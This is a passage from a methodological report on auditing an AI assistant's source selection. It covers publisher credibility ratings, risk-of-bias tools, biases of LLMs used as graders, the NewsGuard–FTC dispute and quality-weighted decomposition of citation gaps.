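Collapsing copies leaves a gap of about 25 points in the supplement example, and the auditor still doesn't know whether the assistant cited better pages than the ones it skipped. To find out, she needs to rate them. Ratings of whole publishers are easy to get, and raters mostly agree about the best and worst news sites. They agree less about the sites in between, and they rarely cover the shops and forums that appear in supplement searches.

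### Publishers, pages, claims and studies

| What the auditor rates | Question she is asking | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Does this site usually follow good practices? | A weak page on a good site, or a sound page on an obscure one |
| Page | Does this page identify its evidence and report it fairly? | A fault in a study that the page describes accurately |
| Claim | Is this statement true? | Everything else on the page |
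| Study | Could the way researchers ran this study have distorted its result? | Whether the page describes the study correctly |

A newspaper with excellent political reporters may run a wellness column that repeats a press release, and a retired pharmacist's blog may summarise every trial correctly. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) point out in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that low-quality sites also often reprint articles from better ones, such as the Associated Press.

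Checking individual claims avoids this problem, but fact-checkers can check only a small fraction of what people publish. It also works poorly for the claim in dispute, because it would grade pages by their conclusions. SourceBench's accuracy grade has the same flaw.

### Who rates publishers, and how

Journalists at NewsGuard, a company that two media executives founded in 2018, score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, these include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. NewsGuard considers a site unreliable if it scores below 60. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) grades sites' factual reporting on a ten-point scale, where higher numbers are worse.

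Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings:

| Rating set | News sites rated |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 |
| An academic list by Lasser and colleagues | 4,767 |
| MBFC | 3,216 |
| Iffy index (unreliable sites only) | 1,388 |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 |
| A panel of professional fact-checkers | 60 |

The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Some of the weak correlations are probably due to the team giving a perfect score to every site missing from the Iffy index. As a result, whatdoesitmean.com got 1.00 on Iffy and 0.00 from the fact-checkers.

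High correlations can also hide disagreements that matter to an audit. Any sensible rater will put Reuters above Natural News, and a few hundred easy comparisons like that will produce a high correlation by themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, MBFC gave the left-wing site Common Dreams 0.75 and Fox News 0.58, while the fact-checkers gave them 0.03 and 0.48. An assistant that cited Common Dreams instead of Fox News would have improved its sources by MBFC's ratings but worsened them by the fact-checkers'.

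Cut-offs are even less reliable. Applying NewsGuard's 60% threshold to all the sets would reject 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those Ad Fontes rated. Fox News would pass with Ad Fontes (0.61) and fail with the other five. Scores also change. NewsGuard's score for Fox News was 57 in the 2022 data and 69.5 in a more recent Wall Street Journal list cited in Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism*. An audit should use the scores themselves rather than a cut-off, and record their date.

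Lin and colleagues also combined the sets into one score for 11,520 sites, after filling in missing ratings statistically. The score captures about 68% of the variation in the ratings and is less affected by one rater's quirks, but it would still reflect any bias that all the raters share. The fact-checkers had rated only 60 of the sites, so more than 99% of the fact-checker ratings used in the score are estimates, though the team's simulations suggest that the estimates are reasonably good. The published score leaves out NewsGuard, which lets researchers print only five of its ratings as examples. An auditor who relies on NewsGuard will also have difficulty showing readers her data.

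### Popularity and quality

Some credibility ratings include popularity. Media Bias/Fact Check's overall credibility tier combines factual accuracy and bias with a site's traffic and age, as Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) note in *Decoding AI Judgment*. A site with many readers may have more to lose from a serious mistake, but unreliable sites can also attract many readers.

Engagement on social media is no better a guide to a source's quality. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* examined links to rated news sites on seven platforms in January 2024. According to PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news*, a user's posts linking to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more engagement than the same user's posts linking to high-quality sites.

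Search engines already rank pages partly by links and similar signals of popularity. An auditor who then rates those pages by a score that includes traffic counts popularity twice, which penalizes small sites with careful articles. For this reason, she should use MBFC's factual-reporting grade instead of its credibility tier. Lin and colleagues measured each site's prominence separately from its quality. When they gave prominent sites more weight, the agreement between raters hardly changed.

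### Rating pages and studies

A page rubric is a list of questions about one page, like the eight criteria in SourceBench. For the supplement, useful questions might be whether the page identifies a study, gives the number of participants, and discloses that its owner sells the product. People can answer narrow questions like these consistently. For the *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026), trained students marked 645 places where 43 news articles attributed information to a source, and their reliability scores exceeded 0.88. Only two of the 13 AI models tested on the same material reached 80% accuracy on one of the tasks.

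Medical reviewers rate studies with risk-of-bias forms. RoB 2, which the health research network Cochrane uses for randomized trials, covers five areas: how researchers assigned people to groups, whether people got the intended treatment, how much data went missing, how researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. The reviewer judges each area as low risk, some concerns or high risk, and the overall judgment can't be better than the worst area.

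The judgment applies to one result, not the whole trial. Suppose the supplement has an obvious taste and participants report their own colds. Participants who recognise the taste may expect fewer colds and report fewer, so the reviewer might rate that result as high risk. The reviewer could still rate a blood test result from the same trial as low risk.

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates all the evidence on an outcome together, as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if:

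- the studies have a serious risk of bias
- their results conflict
- they tested different people or treatments from the ones in the question
- the estimate is imprecise
- unpublished studies seem to be missing

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large. If most supplement trials had the taste problem, and their combined result was consistent with either a useful benefit or no benefit, reviewers might lower the certainty by two levels, from high to low.

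A web page therefore can't have a GRADE rating of its own. One page may describe those trials as proof that the supplement works, while another correctly calls the same low-certainty evidence weak. The auditor needs a study-level tool to judge the evidence and a page rubric to judge the description. Both involve some discretion, and trained reviewers often disagree about the same trial, so at least two people should rate each item separately.

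### AI models as graders

Reading hundreds of pages takes time, so auditors increasingly give the job to language models. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) audited nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they could rate most of the news outlets. Loru and colleagues measured the accuracy of such ratings by giving three models the homepages of 2,302 news sites and asking them to classify each site as reliable or unreliable, without providing any criteria.

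The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 33% of them. This matters a lot when most sources are reliable. If 20 of 100 sites were unreliable, a grader that caught 97% of those and wrongly rejected a third of the rest would flag about 46 sites, more than half of them reliable.

On the 977 sites that MBFC also rated, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each got more than 90% of the high-credibility and low-credibility sites right. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 classed 75% and 66% of the medium-credibility sites as unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them about evenly. AI graders therefore seem to have trouble with the same medium-credibility sites on which human raters disagree.

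The errors also had a political pattern. Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models rejected right-leaning ones substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The cut-off could explain part of this, since random errors would lead to more rejections of right-leaning sites if their scores tended to be closer to 60. Comparing sites with the same NewsGuard score would test that explanation. Whatever the cause, an auditor who used these models to rate sources on a political question could mistake an assistant's avoidance of right-leaning sites for careful judgment of quality.

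*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with six models, found that the models often matched expert ratings but may do so through word associations instead of by applying standards. In the earlier test, the words that models gave as reasons for calling a site unreliable included "deep state" and "big pharma", which also appear on a page that carefully debunks a conspiracy theory. All these models are now well out of date, so an auditor would have to test her own grader.

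### What happens when the grader sees the source's name

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a source label changes how a model rates a text. Four models each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 controversial topics, 4,800 in total. Each model then scored its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 scores. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the text to a person, to someone from France, China or the US, or to an AI model.

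Without labels, average agreement was above 90%. When the label named a person from China, agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek's model, which is made in China, by about 6 points on average and 24 points on international politics. That model scored one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". According to its explanation, a Chinese person should be expected to follow the One-China principle.

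These scores measure agreement with an opinion, not the quality of a source, and many of the effects were much smaller than in the Taiwan example. But the text was identical in every condition, so the label must have caused the difference.

It can be reasonable to consider a source's name. A reader who can't check a claim about drug safety has good reason to trust a health agency over an anonymous account. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models given conflicting facts favoured claims with a named source over claims without one, which may be sensible. They also favoured popular sources, and most models slightly favoured women and older people as sources, though these traits have little to do with whether a fact is right.

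Such preferences can outweigh the content. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on tasks such as choosing a product, a hotel or a paper to cite. The models chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time when it came from a source they preferred and the better item came from one they tended to avoid. Hiding the source or supplying missing information about the item weakened the preference.

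Having a second AI model grade an assistant's citations may not help much. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that source preferences were strongly correlated across models. Both may therefore favour the same famous names, and an auditor would mistake this for good source selection.

Agreement with published ratings is also limited evidence that a model judges sources well. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between a model's credibility scores for eight news brands and MBFC's ratings, but with so few brands the 95% interval ran from 0.26 to 1.00. MBFC publishes its ratings online, so a model may have learned them instead of assessing the brands itself.

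An auditor can reduce these problems by removing the site's name, logo and address before grading. She can use a separate column to record facts such as who owns the site and whether it sells the supplement. She should also grade a sample of pages twice, under a different site name each time. If the same text scores higher under a newspaper's name than under a blog's, the difference shows how much reputation affects the grade.

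### The dispute over political bias

Critics say that publisher ratings reflect the raters' politics. NewsGuard gave the website of Newsmax, a conservative television network, 20 out of 100. A Newsmax spokesman told WTOP News, in *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), that NewsGuard co-founder Steven Brill was a Democratic donor who had started the company to target conservative media and cut off their advertising. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has claimed that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to large left-leaning outlets.

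NewsGuard answers that its criteria are public and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about low scores. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board thinks rating companies mostly lean left, but according to Truthdig it also noted that NewsGuard's scores don't follow ideology closely. The conservative National Review scored 92.5 and CNN 80, while Fox News scored 20 points higher than the liberal channel MS NOW. Truthdig adds that NewsGuard's other founder, Gordon Crovitz, is a former publisher of the Journal. A few scores can't settle the matter. It would be better evidence if conservative and liberal reviewers applied the nine criteria to the same sites and got similar results.

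Researchers have tried something similar with laypeople. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 Twitter users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag before the 2020 US election and half a pro-Biden one. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*).

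The team then had eight professional fact-checkers rate 60 news sites for trustworthiness. By those ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Politically balanced panels of laypeople produced much the same result, and the difference remained when only Republicans rated the sites. The team found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries. A politically neutral rule against sharing low-quality news would therefore have affected the Trump group more.

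*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) used data from Community Notes, a system on X in which a note needs support from users with differing views. Of the posts that notes marked as misleading, 2.3 times as many were by Republicans as by Democrats. Volunteers choose which posts to write notes about, which could affect the ratio, but the raters weren't professional fact-checkers.

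These findings are good evidence against the claim that unequal results prove a rating is biased. They don't show that every rating is fair, and Mosleh and colleagues don't claim that platforms had no bias. The Twitter users were unusually active in politics, and the main study covers only one election. A fair rating of pages about the supplement could easily mark down more favourable pages than unfavourable ones, because shops write so many of the favourable ones.

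### The FTC case

In May 2025 the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records about its ratings and methods. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, claiming that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism. NewsGuard also objected to an FTC condition that effectively stopped Omnicom, an advertising group, from using its ratings. The FTC had attached the condition to Omnicom's merger with Interpublic, another advertising group.

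The FTC dropped its demand in April 2026, after settling with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars them from directing advertisers' money based on views about an outlet's accuracy or journalistic standards unless the advertiser asks. NewsGuard argues the settlement makes the harm worse. A district judge refused to block the FTC's actions for now because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. The appeal judges heard the case on October 6, 2026, and asked NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm, as Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

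Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, did better in a similar case. In August 2025 a judge blocked the FTC's demand for the group's records, finding that Media Matters would probably win its free-speech claim, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

The NewsGuard case is about what the government may do to a company that publishes ratings. NewsGuard could win or lose whether its ratings are accurate or biased, partly because the law also protects biased opinions.

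### When an auditor can rely on a rating

A rating should get similar results from people who disagree about the question. For the supplement, the auditor could ask one person who thinks it works and one who doesn't to mark the same 100 pages as weak or sound. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pages on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each marks 70 of 100 pages as weak and they agree on 80. Chance agreement would be 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so κ would be (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52, which is moderate agreement.

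She should also look at the 20 pages they disagree on. If the enthusiast alone rejected ten unfavourable pages and the sceptic alone rejected ten favourable ones, both were judging pages partly by their conclusions. If they agreed about all the shop pages, the rating might still be good enough for excluding those, but not for choosing between trials.

Agreement between raters isn't enough, because people with opposed views can still share a mistake, such as trusting any site they have heard of. A rating should also predict errors that were unknown when it was made. The auditor could save the ratings, wait six months, and then have checkers who haven't seen the ratings examine new claims from high-rated and low-rated sources. If the checkers found errors in 6% of 200 claims from high-rated sources and 18% of 200 claims from low-rated ones, the difference would be 12 percentage points, with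 a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 18 points, so the rating would be useful.

Counting a source's published corrections is easier than checking its claims, but it can make the more accurate source look worse. A careful newspaper corrects its mistakes while a spam site usually leaves them up, so the newspaper may have more corrections. People measuring accuracy need to look for errors themselves in a random sample of each source's claims.

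The rating should predict errors among favourable and unfavourable sources separately. Otherwise it might only reflect that one side makes more mistakes, and the auditor would mark down good pages on that side. She also has to test the rating on health pages, since one that works for political news may be useless for supplements.

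## Weighting the baseline by quality

Once the auditor has rated the pages in her baseline, she can calculate what share of the cited pages would be favourable if a selector chose only by quality. In the supplement example, that share is 37.5%, compared with the assistant's 30%, so copies and quality together account for all but 7.5 points of the original 40-point gap. But a bad rating can hide a slant or make a fair assistant look slanted.

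### The weighted share

The auditor gives each page a quality weight, a number that sets how much the page counts. The expected favourable share is

E = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of page i, and sᵢ is 1 if the page is favourable and 0 if it is unfavourable. If all the weights are equal, E is just the ordinary share. A cluster of copies gets one weight for the whole cluster.

The simplest weights are 1 for a page that passes the quality criteria and 0 for a page that fails. After the auditor collapses copies in the supplement baseline, 9 of the 31 favourable pages and 15 of the 25 unfavourable pages pass. The expected favourable share is therefore 9/24, or 37.5%.

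The residual gap is the deviation in stance mix that remains after she has accounted for copies and quality. Here it is 7.5 points, which chance easily explains. Ten pages drawn at random from a pool that is 37.5% favourable would include three or fewer favourable ones about 45% of the time.

This doesn't show that the assistant is unbiased. An assistant that cited favourable pages only 20% of the time in the long run would cite three or fewer out of ten in 88% of its answers, so she would expect about the same result from that assistant too. She would need more than 300 independent citations to reliably detect a real difference of 7.5 points.

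Giving failing pages no weight at all is a strong assumption. The table shows what happens if they count for something.

| Weight of a failing page | Expected favourable share | Residual gap in points | Chance of three or fewer favourable pages out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 7.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 11 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 15 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20 | 17% |
| 1 (no adjustment) | 55% | 25 | 10% |

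The residual gap more than doubles if a failing page counts half as much as a passing one. By the logic of Slavin's best-evidence synthesis, shop pages and testimonials should get a weight near 0 only when better evidence exists.

The formula also assumes that the selector picks pages with probability proportional to their weights. A selector that always took the ten best pages might cite a quite different share of favourable pages. If only two of those ten were favourable, the share would be 20%, and the assistant's 30% would look slightly generous to the supplement. An auditor with detailed ratings should calculate both figures.

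### Splitting the gap

| | Favourable share | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 70% | |
| After counting copies once | 55.4% | 14.6 points (copies) |
| After dropping failing pages | 37.5% | 17.9 points (quality) |
| Assistant's citations | 30% | 7.5 points (unexplained) |

Social scientists have split gaps in a similar way since 1955, when the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for comparing rates in two populations. One town may have a higher death rate than another because more of its residents are old, because its residents die at higher rates at each age, or both. Kitagawa's method measures how much each factor contributes. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published versions that use regression, and economists have applied them to pay gaps ever since. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that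 the two approaches have the same aim but coincide only in special circumstances.

The quality step works like the ages of the two towns. Among the 56 distinct pages in the baseline, 32 fail, and 22 of those (69%) are favourable, compared with 37.5% of the pages that pass. If all ten of the assistant's citations pass, the difference in quality between the two lists accounts for

(32/56) × (0.6875 − 0.375) = 0.179

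or 17.9 points. The remaining 7.5 points come from differences in stance among pages that pass.

In a study of pay, the unexplained part of a difference includes the effect of anything the researcher didn't measure, so it is not necessarily all discrimination. *Decomposing mental health inequities* notes the same limit in its own use of the method. When an auditor studies an assistant, the unexplained part is likewise not necessarily all slant, because some of it could come from search wording or blocked sites.

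### The order of the steps

The split between copies and quality depends on which one the auditor deals with first. If she drops the failing pages before collapsing copies, the result depends on whether the press release and the wire story pass:

| Press release | Wire story | Points for quality, taken first | Points for copies, taken second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | 32.5 | 0 |
| Fails | Passes | 39.0 | −6.5 |
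| Passes | Fails | −6.2 | 38.7 |
| Passes | Passes | −0.6 | 33.1 |

If the press release fails, either step removes its 40 copies, and the reduction is attributed to whichever step comes first. The two parts still add up to 32.5 points in every row, leaving a residual gap of 7.5. This is a good reason to focus on the residual gap rather than say that copying "caused" 14.6 points.

Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, compares the problem to instant coffee. A cup needs both powder and water, yet a step-by-step decomposition would credit the pleasure of drinking it to just one of them, depending on which went into the cup first. She recommends reporting each factor's separate effect and then their joint effect. If both the press release and the wire story fail, copies alone account for 14.6 points, quality alone for 32.5, and the joint effect is −14.6 because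 the two steps remove the same pages.

Naszodi tested the methods on census data about how often people in five countries had partners with the same level of education. For Romania between 1977 and 1992, the estimated effect of changing preferences switched from negative to positive when she attributed the joint effect to preferences. For the United States and Portugal, the choice of method hardly mattered.

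The auditor also has to choose which list's favourable shares to use in the calculation. Suppose she combines the results of many supplement questions and gets these made-up figures:

| | Strong pages as a share of all pages | Favourable share of strong pages | Favourable share of weak pages | Favourable share overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 40% | 70% | 58% |
| Assistant | 90% | 40% | 10% | 37% |

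With the baseline's shares, quality explains 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.40), or 15 of the 21 points. With the assistant's shares, it explains 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.40), or −15 points, which leaves 36 unexplained. Among strong pages, the assistant matches the baseline, but nearly all the weak pages it cites are unfavourable. This difference looks minor in the first calculation because the assistant cites few weak pages. The second calculation shows how much it would matter if the assistant cited weak pages as often as the search engine returns them. In the supplement example, she couldn't do the second calculation if all ten citations passed, because there would be no weak citations from which to calculate a share.

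In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in real data. They took 139 subsets of intensive-care records and decomposed the difference between men's and women's death rates, once with each sex as the reference. At least one component changed sign in 27 subsets with ordinary linear regression, and in 76 with TabPFN, a model pre-trained on many datasets. Most of these reversals could be noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Still, the results give an auditor no reason to expect a more sophisticated model to remove the problem.

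In one subset, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Differences in measurements taken at admission explained 2.1 points of this gap when women were the reference group and −0.7 points when men were, although the second figure was not distinguishable from zero. Quintero and colleagues advise researchers to report both results and are wary of averaging them, because an average of two figures with opposite signs hides the disagreement.

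### The Economist's test of Google News

Journalists used an expected share to test a search engine for political bias several years before anyone audited AI assistants this way. In 2018 Donald Trump claimed that Google was suppressing conservative voices, and PJ Media, a conservative blog, claimed that liberal sites got 96% of the results for "Trump" on Google's news page. A high share for liberal sites doesn't prove bias if those sites also publish more, have more readers or make fewer mistakes.

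In 2019, The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics* compared each news site's actual share of results with a prediction. The magazine used a browser with no history in a politically centrist part of Kansas, and searched for 31 terms for each day of 2018. This produced 175,000 links. Its model predicted each site's share of the links for each term from:

- the site's output, meaning how often it covered the topic, according to the media-tracking firm Meltwater
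- its reach, meaning its popularity on social media
- its accuracy, based on ratings by fact-checking sites, the number of Pulitzer prizes it had won, and a YouGov poll of Americans' trust in 37 sources

The Economist found no trend of left-wing sites appearing more often than predicted and right-wing sites less often, as would be expected if Google favoured liberals. Centre-left sites such as the New York Times got the most links, but only about as many as the model predicted. Fox News got more than predicted. Most far-right outlets and Daily Kos, a far-left site, got few links because they had poor trust scores.

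Individual search terms did show gaps, in both directions. The New York Times was over-represented in results for "Trump", as PJ Media had claimed, while Fox News got far more links than expected for "crime". The Economist attributes these gaps to Google mainly favouring viral articles. Left-leaning sites publish the most inflammatory stories about Trump and right-leaning ones publish more gory crime stories, and readers click on both. An audit that only reported an average over all 31 terms would have missed these gaps.

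The Economist also pointed out that its model would be partisan if fact-checkers and Pulitzer voters are. This is the test's most serious weakness. If fact-checkers rated conservative sites too low and Google demoted those sites by the same amount, the prediction would match Google's results almost exactly, and both would be unfair. The Economist also seems to have fitted its model to Google's own results, in which case the weights estimate how much Google rewards accuracy. An auditor who sets the weights herself decides instead how much accuracy *should* count.

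Including reach made sense for The Economist, because Google claims that its results reflect audience size as well as accuracy. It makes less sense for an assistant that is supposed to select good evidence.

### The Stanford audit

Researchers at Stanford University audited Google in the same period without predicting an expected share. Over six months, they collected about 4 million web addresses from the first page of results for every candidate for federal office in 2018, according to Stanford News' *Search results not biased along party lines, Stanford scholars find*. They scored each news source's partisanship by who shared it among about 44,000 Twitter users who had mostly retweeted either Trump or Hillary Clinton. They left out campaign sites, social media and encyclopedia entries, which they couldn't score meaningfully.

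Most of the sources were centrist, with slightly more from the centre-left. There were also peaks of highly partisan sources on the left and especially on the right. The team found no bias for either party, and team member Jeff Hancock said the algorithm "emphasizes authoritative sources".

The findings support the first of these conclusions better than the second. A partisanship score based on retweets doesn't measure authority, so a page of centrist sources could be careful or careless. The audit is decent evidence that Google wasn't excluding one side, but it can't show whether sites of equal quality got equal treatment, which The Economist tried to test.

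### The dispute over quality scores

Medical researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether to weight studies by quality score in a meta-analysis. In 1999 Peter Jüni and colleagues used each of 25 published scales to sort the same 17 trials into high and low quality. The trials compared two kinds of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients recovering from surgery.

With six of the scales, the high-quality trials found the newer heparin no better than the standard one, while the low-quality trials favoured the newer one. With seven others, only the high-quality trials showed a benefit. The remaining twelve scales gave similar results for both groups. A reviewer could therefore have reached either conclusion about the drug, depending on which respectable-looking scale they chose.

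The total scores were less informative than whether the people assessing the outcome knew which drug each patient had received. When they knew, the trials exaggerated the benefit by an average of 35%, though the confidence interval ran from 1% to 57%. Jüni and colleagues concluded that reviewers should examine such features one at a time.

In 1994, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland called quality scoring perhaps "the most insidious form of subjectivity masquerading as objectivity", in a passage quoted in the University of Bristol's *Investigating and dealing with bias*. He objected that a score merges objective facts with arbitrary judgements and can obscure why studies disagree. An older edition of Cochrane's handbook "emphatically discouraged" scales that produce a summary score.

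In 2001 Greenland and Keith O'Rourke argued against using the scores as weights. Giving a biased study less weight still leaves some of its bias in the average. For example, if a sound trial finds no benefit and a biased one finds a benefit of 6 points, their average is 3. Halving the biased trial's weight lowers the average to 2, but the right answer is 0. Greenland and O'Rourke preferred to model the effect of each study feature directly.

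The main alternative, the quality-effects model, uses the measured quality of studies to adjust their weights. *A quality-effects model for meta-analysis* introduced it in 2008. The tutorial *Mastering meta‐analysis in Microsoft Excel with MetaXL add‐in* explains that the model ranks studies on a relative scale, so it makes little difference when they are all of similar quality. Doi, one of the model's developers, defends it in *Evidence synthesis for medical decision making*. He argues that nobody can quantify the bias of each study, but that a quality score only has to move weight from worse studies to better ones. He thinks ignoring quality altogether is worse than using such a score.

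In *Comparison of bias adjustment methods in meta-analysis*, Stone, Glass and colleagues (2019) tried several kinds of adjustment, including weighting, regression and expert estimates, on two examples from the medical literature. All gave similar answers, and the team judged the quality-effects model to have fewer limitations than the others. However, they tested only two examples, and Doi is a co-author. Researchers do use the model, and JBI, an evidence-based healthcare organisation in Adelaide, says in its notice *Quality effects meta-analysis in Stata* that medical papers increasingly cite it.

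Doi's defence is fairly persuasive for an audit, because the auditor wants to know which pages a careful selector would prefer, not how well the supplement works. For that, a good ranking is more useful than a measure of each page's bias. But Jüni's result still applies directly to her audit. If a stricter set of criteria passed 6 favourable and 14 unfavourable pages, the expected favourable share would be 30% and the residual gap would be zero. If a looser set passed 15 and 17, the gap would be about 17 points. She should choose several sensible sets of criteria before seeing the assistant's citations, calculate the gap under each, and report the range.

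### Controlling for too little or too much

Researchers testing for discrimination face the same difficulty when they compare the people an organisation selected with a "qualified pool". Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, point out that deciding who counts as qualified is like deciding which variables to control for. Leaving out a relevant variable can make an organisation appear to discriminate. For example, a fair bank may look biased if it considers payment history, which differs between racial groups, and the researcher has no data on it.

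An auditor could make this mistake with the supplement. Suppose three of the nine favourable pages that pass rely on a trial that a journal later retracted. The assistant checks for retractions, but the auditor doesn't. If she had, the expected share would have been 6/21, or about 29%, and nearly all of the remaining gap would have disappeared.

Including the wrong variable has the opposite effect. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shown less racial disparity, or possibly none, because it would have treated the unjustified rule as a legitimate reason. Similarly, controlling for neighbourhood would hide redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods.

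Jung and colleagues examined 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times higher for Black and Hispanic people. After the team controlled for everything the police had recorded before the frisk, the odds were only about 1.2 times higher, but some of those details may have had little to do with whether somebody was carrying a weapon.

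To see how misleading this could be, the team simulated officers who ignored race but relied on details that predicted risk poorly. Among people equally likely to have a weapon, the odds of being frisked were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. A regression with all the controls showed almost no difference.

To solve this, they use every recorded detail to estimate how likely each person is to have a weapon, then compare frisk rates among people with similar estimates. A detail therefore counts only as far as it predicts weapons. The method can still go wrong if officers noticed something relevant that they didn't record, so the team also tests how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

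An auditor can similarly weight each feature of a page by how well it predicts factual errors. Shop pages, for example, are mostly favourable, so marking a page down for belonging to a shop may partly mean marking it down for its stance. If six of the favourable pages failed only because a shop hosts them, passing them would raise the expected share to 15/30, or 50%, and the residual gap to 20 points. They should pass if shop pages that cite a trial make no more mistakes about it than other pages do, which the auditor can check.

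An assistant that rejects every shop page might be applying that rule equally to evidence for and against a supplement. It wouldn't be slanted then, but if the rule is poor, its users will still miss good evidence for the supplement.

### When the conclusion enters the score

The worst variable to include in the quality weights is the page's own answer to the disputed question. SourceBench's accuracy grade partly depends on that answer, and a grader can also factor it in without noticing, by finding unwelcome conclusions less credible.

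Suppose the auditor's ratings ignore evidence completely and just multiply the weight of every favourable page by λ. With F favourable and U unfavourable pages, the expected share is λF / (λF + U). For any assistant whose favourable share a is above 0% and below 100%, a value of λ exists that makes the gap zero:

λ = aU / ((1 − a)F)

In the collapsed supplement baseline, the weight for each favourable page is (0.3 × 25) / (0.7 × 31), or about 0.35. Counting each favourable page as roughly a third of a page would therefore appear to explain the whole gap, whether the assistant chose its sources for their quality or for their conclusions.

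A much smaller error, with λ at about 0.71, would remove the 7.5 points left after the pass-or-fail test. A grader who wrongly rejected two or three of the nine good favourable pages would have nearly the same effect.

A page's conclusion can be a good reason to doubt it. If a dozen good trials find that a supplement does nothing, a page that reports a 90% reduction in colds is probably wrong, even if its author seems careful. But a quality score that includes this judgement depends on an answer to the disputed question, so the auditor can't use it to test whether the assistant favoured that answer.

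To check her ratings, she can make a second version of some pages that reverses the conclusion but keeps the methods the same. A grader judging only the evidence should give both versions the same score. If the favourable versions score lower, her quality ratings partly reflect the pages' stance.

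## Expert-curated reference lists such as clinical guidelines

On some medical questions, experts have already searched for the relevant studies and chosen among them, so an auditor doesn't have to rate the sources herself. She can use the experts' list as a gold source set and compare the assistant's citations with it. In a July 2026 test, three AI assistants found, on average, between 17% and 63% of the studies on such lists. A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean an assistant chose poorly, because experts who review the same question separately can disagree just as much.

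### Building the set

A clinical guideline is a set of treatment recommendations, usually from a panel of doctors and researchers. If a guideline on colds advises against the supplement, the auditor should start from that recommendation, because the guideline's full reference list will also include papers on cough syrup and handwashing.

Next, she extracts the studies the panel used as evidence for the recommendation and leaves out those it cited as background. *How explicable are differences between reviews*, which compares eight reviews of physical activity programmes, notes that the two were often difficult to tell apart. An auditor with many questions can automate some of the work. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) contains 32,155 recommendations from 4,792 guidelines, though it tests whether AI models can identify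 and follow the advice, not which studies they cite.

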